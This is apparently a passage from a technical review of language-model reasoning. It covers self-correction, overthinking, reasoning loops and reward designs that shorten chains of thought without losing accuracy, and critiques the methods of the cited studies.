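An expression of doubt might help because it puts information into the text. A model's internal state may carry signs that something is wrong, but its reasoning can continue unchanged. Once the model has written "I'm not sure this is right", every later token also depends on those words. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. It separates the doubt, which provides information, from the correction, which the model must then make.

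They first looked for attempts in which a model went wrong, corrected itself and reached the right answer. They called a correction reactive if it followed a visible error, such as a contradiction, and proactive if the model doubted a step without one. Six models without reasoning training made successful corrections in less than 1% of their 4,800 attempts each, and nearly all of these were reactive. Four reasoning-trained models did so in 13–16% of attempts, and 22–35% of those corrections were proactive. Qwen3-8B made 755 successful corrections, while its base model made 22. Later training made a large difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, partly because two of the four reasoning-trained models had learned by imitating R1's outputs.

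On average, only 24.4% of the unprompted doubts came when the reasoning was wrong, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the smaller of the two R1 models. Kim and colleagues argue that the doubts are still valuable because many errors never produce a visible contradiction, and the model would otherwise continue to a wrong answer.

They support this with a proof. Let $H$ be the entropy of the model's probabilities over possible final answers, with a starting value of $H_0$. Suppose that whenever $H$ is above some level $\eta$, the model expresses doubt at each step with a probability of at least $\rho$, and that each doubt lowers $H$ by at least $\delta$. The expected number of steps until $H$ reaches $\eta$ is then at most

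$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

With $H_0 = 2$, $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this is 380 steps. Even rare doubts would eventually settle the answer. But the proof assumes that every doubt is informative, which is the main point in dispute. Low entropy also means only that the model has settled on an answer, which could be wrong.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They took failed attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut them off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through, and let the models continue, either with nothing added as a control or after a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" The added doubts led to recovery in about 15% of the failed attempts. When the cut came at 90%, almost no attempts recovered in the control, so the added words account for the recoveries at that point. These words didn't identify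 the error, and "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked nearly as well as "Wait".

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the effect of a doubt, but it used only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often a doubt turns a right answer wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right, and a doubt corrects 15% of the 30 failures. The model gains 4.5 right answers, but it would lose as many if doubts also turned 6.4% of its 70 right answers wrong. The cue that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used turned 17–37% of right answers wrong, although they applied it to complete attempts.

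Kim and colleagues also trained models to stop expressing doubt. They asked each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, kept 800 correct solutions, and trained the model to imitate them. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the larger R1 model then solved 13 instead of 24, and Qwen3-8B-Base solved 1 instead of 5. The scores may have dropped partly because problems that a model can solve without hesitating are probably easier, and training on easy solutions could itself lower performance. Training a control group on 800 ordinary solutions would have helped to rule this out.

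Training models to write "wait" had mixed results. When models imitated 800 solutions that each contained "wait" 77 times on average, some more than doubled their scores on the AIME, while others got much worse. The models that got worse had given very low probabilities to words like "wait" before training. This agrees with what Gandhi and colleagues found about existing habits, and suggests that copying the word doesn't help a model that can't use it to correct itself.

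### Finding a better answer and not using it

Recent commercial models also struggle to act on what they find. In *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), eleven models attempted 400 rebus puzzles, which hide a word or phrase in pictures, characters and their arrangement. Other language models labelled each step of the visible reasoning with the candidate answer, the clues used, and whether the two agreed.

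After finding a better interpretation, GPT-5.5 failed to adopt it in 7.7% of cases and Doubao 2.1 Pro in 60.2%. Of the chains of thought that explicitly noted a conflict between an answer and the clues, 32.7–66.9% contained no effective revision afterwards. Overall, the models corrected 3–23% of their initially wrong answers. These figures aren't fully comparable across models, because OpenAI's two models showed an average of only 105–154 characters of reasoning per puzzle, probably a summary, while Kimi K3 showed more than 19,000.

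To find out what held the models back, Guo and colleagues stopped two Qwen models at a point where they had a wrong answer and had noticed a conflict. One version of each model continued with its earlier reasoning in view. The other started afresh with only the puzzle and a neutral list of the clues and conflicts:

| Model | Kept the wrong answer: with earlier reasoning, without | Reached the right answer: with earlier reasoning, without |
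|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | 57%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | 48%, 9% | 11%, 16% |

The earlier reasoning made the models keep wrong answers, as one would expect if a model treats its own text as evidence. But removing it mostly led to different wrong answers, and caused more errors where the model had been right. Choosing among answers was also difficult. When Qwen 3.7 Plus started afresh three times per puzzle, it found the right answer for 16 of the 60 puzzles but selected it for only 10.

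### Revision without words

Models can also change their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Because the model was trained with varying numbers of passes, researchers can read off the answer it would give after each one.

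On 260 multiple-choice questions, the model reversed its answer in 32% of cases. Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes, and then a different one led for at least three and became the final answer. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, it abandoned the wrong option whose meaning was closest to the question, so it seems to have begun with a superficial match.

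The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. The paper also reports 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal than in cases without one. This is probably a relative difference, since a gap of 34 points would put accuracy without a reversal at about 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But the two groups may contain different questions, which could make revision look more helpful than it is. Comparisons of written corrections have the same flaw, though there it could make revision look less helpful.

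One small model with an unusual design can revise an answer without writing "wait", and without reinforcement learning for self-correction. This is little evidence about R1, but if ordinary models do something similar between tokens, counts of written corrections will miss it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start from the points where a model is about to write "wait". From each point, researchers would sample many continuations that begin with the word and many that begin with a neutral phrase, with the same token limit for both. If $s$ is the text up to that point, the effect of the doubt is

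$$\Delta(s) = P(\text{correct}\mid s, \text{"wait"}) - P(\text{correct}\mid s, \text{neutral phrase})$$

Both groups share the same problem and the same earlier reasoning, including any mistakes, so neither difficulty nor earlier errors can distort the comparison. Some of the points must come from attempts that are going well, so that the average counts answers that were made wrong as well as answers that were corrected. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions.

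To learn what reinforcement learning contributes, researchers would run the test on a model from before and after training. Training could improve self-correction by teaching the model where to express doubt or what to do next. Swapping the two versions separates these effects:

| Who chose where to doubt | Base model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Starting point | Effect of learning what to do after a doubt |
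| Trained model | Effect of learning where to doubt | Both effects together |

The swap is imperfect because each version would sometimes have to continue text unlike its own, but the possible outcomes are still easy to tell apart. If training only taught the model to say "wait", the word would become more frequent, but $\Delta$ would be no higher in any other cell than at the starting point. If training taught real self-correction, $\Delta$ would rise, mostly because of attempts that had already gone wrong.

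## When does longer reasoning stop helping?

Longer reasoning stops helping at a point that varies with the model and the problem. On easy questions, reasoning-trained models often reach the right answer early and use much of the remaining text to confirm it. On hard questions, accuracy can keep rising over much longer responses. Eventually, a model may drop a good approach or a right answer, follow irrelevant details, or repeat itself until it hits the token limit. Incorrect responses tend to be longer than correct ones, but that doesn't show that length causes errors, because models also write more when they are stuck.

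### How to find the point

*ShorterBetter* (2025) defines the optimal reasoning length for a question as the shortest length at which a model reliably gives a correct answer. A single chain of thought can't reveal this length, so researchers estimate it indirectly:

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance | Find where the right answer, or the model's final answer, first occurs in the chain | The model may have had no good reason to stop there |
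| Cutting | Stop the chain at set points and make the model answer at once | A forced answer can be right by luck |
| Training to different lengths | Train copies of a model to write more or less, then compare their accuracy | The training changes more than length |

*Critical Thinking* (2025) found that the best reasoning length differed for each combination of model and task, and was longer for reasoning-trained models than for ordinary chat models.

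### Rechecking a settled answer

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early account of overthinking. It reports that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, produced 13 solutions when asked for 2 plus 3. The first was correct and used 39 of the output's 901 tokens. Later solutions counted objects, used algebra, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

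Chen and colleagues then looked for the first right answer in responses to three sets of maths problems. When a response contained a right answer, the first solution was right in more than 92% of cases, and it generally used less than 60% of the tokens. The second solution often repeated the method of the first. On MATH-500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest, although hard problems took more tokens overall.

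Models recheck wrong answers as well as right ones. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point where a model's final answer first appears, whether or not it is right. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses to MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one 95.78% of the time. Across six maths sets, the text after this point made up 39.8% of the reasoning in right responses and 42.5% in wrong ones. Most of it rechecked the answer without changing it.

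Such rechecking can lower accuracy when there is a token limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, some reasoning chains were cut off before the model stated a final answer. On four of the maths sets, an average of 23.2% of these unfinished chains already contained the correct answer.

### Losing a right answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut chains of thought after every step and added a phrase that made the model answer immediately. They call extra reasoning "verbose" if the final answer is still right, and "harmful" if the model had the right answer at some earlier cut but finished with a wrong one. Most of their tests involved images, but they also tested two models on text alone:

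| Model and test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with the full chain | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer | Average steps: full chain, first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126, 29 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373, 30 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177, 31 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514, 145 |

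A real system couldn't stop at the first right answer without the answer key. The method also counts a question as solved if any of the many forced answers was right. GPQA questions have four options, so ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. Successive forced answers are far from independent, but some of the early right answers were probably luck.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions. In their image tests, harmful overthinking was more common in free-form questions (24%) than in multiple-choice ones (11%). But if the free-form questions were harder, the models would have had more wrong final answers there anyway. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces the effect of luck by measuring the share of right answers at each point where the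 reasoning is cut off, then taking the earliest point with the highest share.

A more realistic rule is to stop once the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps. Across the image tests, stopping after five unchanged steps shortened the average chain from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two shortened it to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The steps this rule removed had therefore corrected more answers than they had made wrong.

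Some correct answers still became wrong. A judge model examined 4,842 such cases and attributed most of them to faulty logic or misread images rather than arithmetic. In one case, a model was asked which population in a food web would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It correctly answered krill, then changed its answer to herring, even though its own explanation stated that herring would increase.

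### Models trained to different lengths

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared models that had learned to reason at different lengths. They used reinforcement learning to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, and the first also on code. Some runs had no length penalty, and the others had penalties of various strengths.

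Nohara and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when its outputs averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when they averaged more than 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths tests, accuracy was still rising at the greatest lengths they tried. It went from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, included in an earlier version of the paper, also did better with longer outputs. The researchers suggest that a model still learning to reason needs long outputs to explore.

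To explain why accuracy falls when reasoning gets very long, the researchers compared a model's accuracy with how often its most common answer was right. Suppose a model answers one problem ten times. With moderately long reasoning, eight answers are right. With longer reasoning, five are right and the other five are all different. The most common answer is right in both cases, but accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. In most of the tests, the most common answer was right more often as reasoning got longer, even after accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. A developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore benefit from longer reasoning than a user who sees only one.

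Token limits don't explain the decline, which remained for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B when the team raised the limit in testing from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. But a length penalty also changes what a model learns, so these runs can't isolate the effect of length. All three models are also small.

### Abandoning a good approach

A long chain of reasoning can consist of many short attempts. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "underthinking" to mean abandoning a promising approach before working it out. In their example, QwQ-32B-Preview began with an approach that could have solved the problem, but left it after 411 tokens. It then wrote about 7,270 more, changing approach repeatedly, before guessing. On average, reasoning-trained models used 225% more tokens and changed approach 418% more often when their answers were wrong than when they were right.

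The paper also reports that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer. This figure may be much too high. Two language models judged the approaches after being shown the right answer, and in a check they accepted about 18% of the bad ones. If such errors were independent, a response with ten bad approaches would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges accepted.

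Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang, Liu and colleagues cut the odds of words such as "alternatively" to about a twentieth of their usual value during the first 600 tokens of each approach. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ, from 61.4% to 64.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 73.8% to 74.8% for R1. But the gains were not proportional to the reduction in switching. QwQ gained the most although it used such words only 14% less often, while R1 used them 59% less often and gained one point. When Hwang and colleagues blocked a wider set of words completely, two strong models became less accurate, so delaying a change of approach may be safer than preventing it.

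### Distraction and invented support

Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). In the simplest task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. To compare reasoning lengths, they requested different amounts of reasoning and, separately, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

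When prompts included irrelevant statistics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning grew, regardless of how the length was varied. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such drop when more reasoning was requested. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less. In their chains of thought, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

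In another task, the models predicted students' grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours, which were the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles, longer answers from Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate than shorter answers to the same puzzle, but requesting more reasoning had no consistent effect on Claude Opus 4 or o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that requesting a set amount of reasoning may limit aimless exploration. Alternatively, the longest answers may have come from attempts that had already gone wrong. These tasks were chosen to expose failures, and on ordinary grade-school maths, accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning.

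Reasoning also can't supply a fact that a model never learned. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them search. At higher effort, OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, with almost no change in accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the share of wrong answers to one set of questions rose by about 25 percentage points. At lower effort, the model had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong.

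In one reasoning chain, a model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing supporting details. Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B instead became more cautious when they reasoned for longer. They gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because they declined more questions.

### Chains that never end

Some reasoning chains repeat the same text until they reach the token limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured this on AIME problems at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned by imitating QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones.

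The gap between teacher and student suggests that imperfect imitation causes many of these loops. Suppose at some point the teacher takes the next useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student hasn't learned which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable choice, so the student always does it at temperature zero. Each repetition makes the next one more likely. At higher temperatures, the loops largely disappear, but the student models still write much more than their teacher.

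In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems likely to cause repetitive loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Every kind of model sometimes repeated strings of digits, but mainly reasoning-trained models repeated whole statements. Qwen3-8B looped on statements in 10.4% of responses, compared with 1.7% for its base model. The combined rate for both kinds of loop was 62.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning switched on.

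Statement loops usually began when a model was stuck. It first repeated the same ideas in different words, with a burst of words such as "But" and "Wait", and only later repeated sentences word for word. On ordinary competition problems, when models chose tokens with some randomness, Duan and colleagues found loops in at most 10% of any model's responses.

### Why wrong answers are longer

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that accuracy rises with length, peaks and then declines. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), a model called Nemotron-4B answered each AIME 2024 problem 32 times, and accuracy fell steadily as responses got longer. The paper takes this as confirmation that the extra reasoning is largely unproductive.

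This pattern can appear even if longer reasoning does no harm. Some of it comes from differences in difficulty, as with the average lengths that Fatemi and colleagues reported. A chain that runs into the token limit has the greatest possible length and usually counts as wrong. Models also tend to stop when they find an answer that seems to work.

Suppose a model tries up to five approaches to a problem, one after another. Each takes 1,000 tokens and has a 30% chance of producing a right answer that the model can confirm. The model stops once it confirms an answer, and if all five approaches fail, it guesses wrong. Its right answers average about 2,300 tokens and its wrong ones 5,000. Yet allowing five approaches instead of one raises the share of problems it solves from 30% to 83%.

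Difficulty explains only part of the pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers from R1 to each AIME 2024 problem. Choosing the shortest gave 82.6% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for an average answer and 79.8% for the most common one. Length therefore helps predict errors even among answers to the same question. But the model in the example would show the same pattern, because its shortest attempts are those where an early approach worked.

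Longer reasoning could still cause errors, either because each step may introduce a mistake or because a model may struggle to keep track of a very long text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) favours the second explanation, attributing the problem to the model's limited capacity for attention. To show that length causes errors, researchers have to change the length of the reasoning while keeping the question and model the same. Asking a model to reason for longer comes close to this, so Claude Opus 4's loss of accuracy on the fruit questions is better evidence than any comparison of right and wrong answers.

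### When extra checking is worthwhile

Checking an answer helps most when it is likely to be wrong. If a second look corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 1% of right ones wrong, it raises accuracy by 14.5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time, but by only about half a point for one that is right 95% of the time.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, R1's longer answers came with a larger accuracy advantage on harder problems. On elementary-school problems, R1 scored 97.1% with an average of 845 tokens, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model, scored 96.3% with 213 tokens. On MATH-500, R1 scored 96.4% with 2,704 tokens, while the ordinary model scored 86.8% with 593. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that answered without reasoning scored 81–97% on easy questions but only 4–32% on hard ones, so reasoning had far more room to improve accuracy on the hard questions.

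The models in these comparisons differ in more than the length of their reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same model with and without a chain of thought. Qwen3's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 58.3% with a chain of thought and 25.0% without. The losses from early stopping and the AIME 2025 results of Nohara and colleagues suggest that the later parts of a chain can also be useful.

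The value of a check also depends on what the model is checking. Chang and colleagues regard repeated checks on a finished answer as redundant, but not checks on intermediate steps, which can catch a mistake before it affects the answer. Even the repeated checks may help a model judge how far to trust its answer, since Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence became better calibrated as chains of thought went on.

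## Can training shorten output without making it worse?

Training can often halve a model's output on easier maths problems with little or no loss of accuracy. It works best when only correct answers are rewarded for being short. If every answer is penalised for its length, a short wrong answer can score above a long right one, and in several experiments accuracy collapsed as answers shrank. Shortening answers to open-ended questions is harder, because no check separates right answers from wrong ones. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much larger ones.

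### The danger of charging for every token

The most direct method subtracts a cost for each token:

$$R = c - \lambda\,\ell$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\lambda$ is the cost per token. The table compares a cost of 0.0002 per token with a bonus of $0.5 \times (1 - \ell/8{,}000)$ that only right answers can earn:

| Answer | Cost on every answer | Bonus for right answers only |
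|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.6 | 1.375 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | −0.2 | 1.125 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.1 | 0 |

With the length penalty, the short wrong answer scores higher than the 6,000-token right one, so a model that needs a long answer to solve the problem would score higher by giving a short guess. With the bonus, every right answer up to 8,000 tokens scores at least 1 and every wrong answer scores 0, so shortening a wrong answer doesn't raise its score.

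Halving the length penalty would also restore the order in this example, but it would not help with a problem the model never solves. All the answers to such a problem have $c = 0$, so their rewards differ only by length, and training reinforces the shortest wrong answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, call this a compensatory effect, because a policy can raise its reward through length alone. At every penalty strength they tried, outputs shrank rapidly and task performance fell.

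The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the same failure under GRPO, where accuracy can collapse as outputs get shorter, often early in training. One remedy in the survey, GRPO-λ, applies the length penalty only to the questions the model already answers correctly most often.

### Limits, bonuses and budgets

DAPO's length penalty applies only to answers that come close to the token limit. If $L_{\max}$ is the limit and $L_s$ the width of a window below it, the penalty is

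$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le L_{\max} - L_s \\ \dfrac{L_{\max} - L_s - \ell}{L_s} & L_{\max} - L_s < \ell \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & \ell > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

*DAPO* (2025) uses a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the length limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a penalty window covering the last 4,000, a 14,000-token answer loses half a point and a 12,000-token answer loses nothing. The penalty is meant to make training more stable, not to save tokens on ordinary answers. *DAPO* explains that developers usually punish any answer that the limit cuts off, which adds noise because the reasoning may have been sound.

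DAPO gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer with the full length penalty scores 0 and still beats a short wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) shows that the penalty must be halved if wrong answers score 0 instead of −1, because otherwise a right answer with the full penalty would only tie with a short wrong one.

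Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned from a reward that compares the lengths of several answers to the same question. Its length term is

$$S = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right answer receives $S$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives $S$ only when it is negative, so it can lose points for length but never gain any. However, if every answer is wrong, the shorter ones still score higher. When Li and colleagues trained a model with this rule, the run collapsed. They blame the penalty's independence from correctness, and left the method out of their comparison.

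In L1, a method that Aggarwal and Welleck published in 2025, the prompt states how many tokens the model should use. The reward subtracts a cost for missing that target $n^*$ in either direction:

$$R = c - \alpha\,|\,n^* - \ell\,|$$

The user can then choose a length for each question. But with a target of 1,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.0003$, a right answer of 5,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens. The reward can also encourage padding, because a right answer of 400 tokens loses 0.18 points for being too short. A variant called L1-Max avoids this by treating the stated length as an upper limit.

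### Penalising only what follows the answer

A penalty on total length doesn't distinguish the work that leads to an answer from the rechecking that comes after it. Chang and colleagues, who measured how much reasoning follows the first appearance of the final answer, built a reward called APR on that measurement:

$$R = c\,(1 - \beta\,\ell_{\text{after}})$$

Here $\ell_{\text{after}}$ is the number of reasoning tokens after the answer first appears, and $\beta$ is the penalty per token, set to 0.0002 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.0005 for a 7-billion-parameter one. A right answer followed by 1,400 tokens of rechecking, about the average in the sampled training outputs, scores 0.72 with the lower penalty and 0.30 with the higher one. With the higher penalty, a right answer followed by more than 2,000 such tokens gets a negative score, lower than a wrong answer's. Restricting the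 penalty to right answers is therefore not enough unless the total penalty also stays smaller than the reward for being right.

They compared APR with L1-Max and the original models, two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, under a limit of 8,192 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy and average length:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.5B | 85.1%, 3,112 tokens | 19.2%, 7,278 tokens |
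| L1-Max, 1.5B | 84.8%, 1,899 tokens | 28.8%, 2,893 tokens |
| APR, 1.5B | 84.7%, 1,513 tokens | 29.0%, 3,767 tokens |
| Original, 7B | 86.7%, 3,274 tokens | 37.7%, 6,707 tokens |
| L1-Max, 7B | 90.2%, 2,125 tokens | 44.8%, 4,041 tokens |
| APR, 7B | 90.3%, 1,494 tokens | 44.0%, 3,051 tokens |

Across five maths tests, APR and L1-Max both cut the smaller model's average output length by 53%. For the larger model, APR cut it by 57% and L1-Max by 44%. The smaller L1 model had an advantage, because its training started from a version that already had 1,750 extra steps of reinforcement learning. APR also removed more of the rechecking. In the smaller model, text after the answer made up 14% of the reasoning with APR and 28% with L1-Max.

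The gains in accuracy on AIME 2024 depend heavily on the token limit, which often cut off the original models before they gave an answer. DLER-R1-7B, another model trained to reason briefly, averaged about 3,200 tokens in each of two sets of tests. With the limit of 8,192 tokens, Chang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 51.3%, about 14 points above the original model's 37.7%. Li and colleagues allowed longer outputs and measured 49.5%, about 3 points below the original model's 52.4%.

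### Losses on hard problems and on easy ones

Li and colleagues also compared ways of controlling length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Two runs used a fixed limit. Two others used a method by Arora and Zanette, which penalises right answers according to how their length compares with the average for the same question. GR3 is Li and colleagues' own method:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
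|---|---|---|
| GRPO without length control | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 tokens | 86.5%, 1,438 tokens |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 tokens | 87.6%, 2,918 tokens |
| Relative penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 tokens | 76.0%, 1,349 tokens |
| Relative penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
| GR3 | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

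The 4,000-token limit lowered scores by 8.5 points on the harder test and by less than one point on the easier one. A single limit doesn't adjust for problems that need more work. The relative penalty instead preserved accuracy on hard problems but lowered it by up to 27 points on easier ones, where the model learned to reason too little.

An analysis by Chang and colleagues may explain the losses on easy problems. The losses would occur because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose both answers in a group of two are right, with 1,000 and 1,100 tokens after the answer. At $\beta = 0.0002$ their rewards are 0.80 and 0.78, and the division makes their advantages +1 and −1. Halving $\beta$ halves the gap between the rewards but leaves the advantages unchanged. A group with one right and one wrong answer would also have advantages of +1 and −1, so 100 extra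 tokens on an easy question can affect training as much as a wrong answer on another question.

Chang and colleagues avoided this by training with DAPO, which skips questions that the model always or never answers correctly. GRPO took 250 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached in 50. They attribute the faster start to DAPO's penalty near the token limit, although the two algorithms differ in other ways.

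### Multiplying instead of subtracting

GR3 multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers to the same question. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value Li and colleagues chose, a right answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so a model can't compensate for errors by being brief. Comparing each answer with the group average also allows more text on hard problems, where all the answers tend to be long.

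The strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, still matters. Li and colleagues tried several values in a short trial and kept the largest one that almost never discouraged a top-scoring answer of average length. When they set $\alpha$ to 1, outputs became much shorter but accuracy improved little over the starting model. They also left out questions on which every answer earned the top score.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, GR3 scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, while ordinary GRPO scored 57.1% with 11,079. On MATH-500, GR3 scored 94.0% with 1,764 tokens, and GRPO scored 92.1% with 5,006. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, GR3 used 32% fewer tokens than GRPO but scored slightly lower, at 41.6% compared with 42.4%.

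Li and colleagues suggest that maths accuracy rose because shorter reasoning concentrates the learning signal on the steps that matter. That would ease the credit-assignment problem, but their experiments don't isolate this cause.

### Why open-ended answers are harder to shorten

A maths reward can treat all correct answers as equally good and then prefer the shortest. Length is harder to control in open-ended writing, such as a letter of advice or a short story. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Padding is hard to tell from useful detail, and no threshold shows when an answer is good enough for brevity to take priority. Competing answers also often have similar scores, so a small adjustment for length can change which ones training reinforces.

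GR3 can be used with graded scores. Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, against a reward model. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average answer length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. GR3 raised the score to 92.8 and left the average length almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens.

Weng and colleagues found a weakness, however. GR3 changes the rewards before the algorithm compares them, so it can turn encouragement into discouragement. Their own method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), calculates the advantage $A_i$ of each answer from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

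$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g\,h_i$$

The number $h_i$ is above zero only if the answer already has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average for such answers. It grows as the answer gets shorter, up to 1. The strength $\lambda_g$ is higher when the good answers have similar scores and lower when one is clearly better. Training therefore encourages answers based on their quality, and length affects only how strongly it does so.

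The following example applies both methods to four answers to one question. It uses $\alpha = 0.3$ for GR3 and the paper's main strength settings for QGLAS, with the full bonus for an answer half as long as the average good one. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation:

| Quality score | Tokens | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with GR3 | Advantage with QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
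| 0.72 | 1,400 | +0.040 | −0.055 | +0.040 |
| 0.70 | 800 | +0.020 | +0.012 | +0.038 |
| 0.66 | 400 | −0.020 | +0.047 | −0.020 |
| 0.64 | 600 | −0.040 | −0.004 | −0.040 |

GR3 discourages the best answer and encourages the third-best most strongly because that answer is short. QGLAS keeps the sign of every answer's advantage and gives the second-best answer almost the same advantage as the best.

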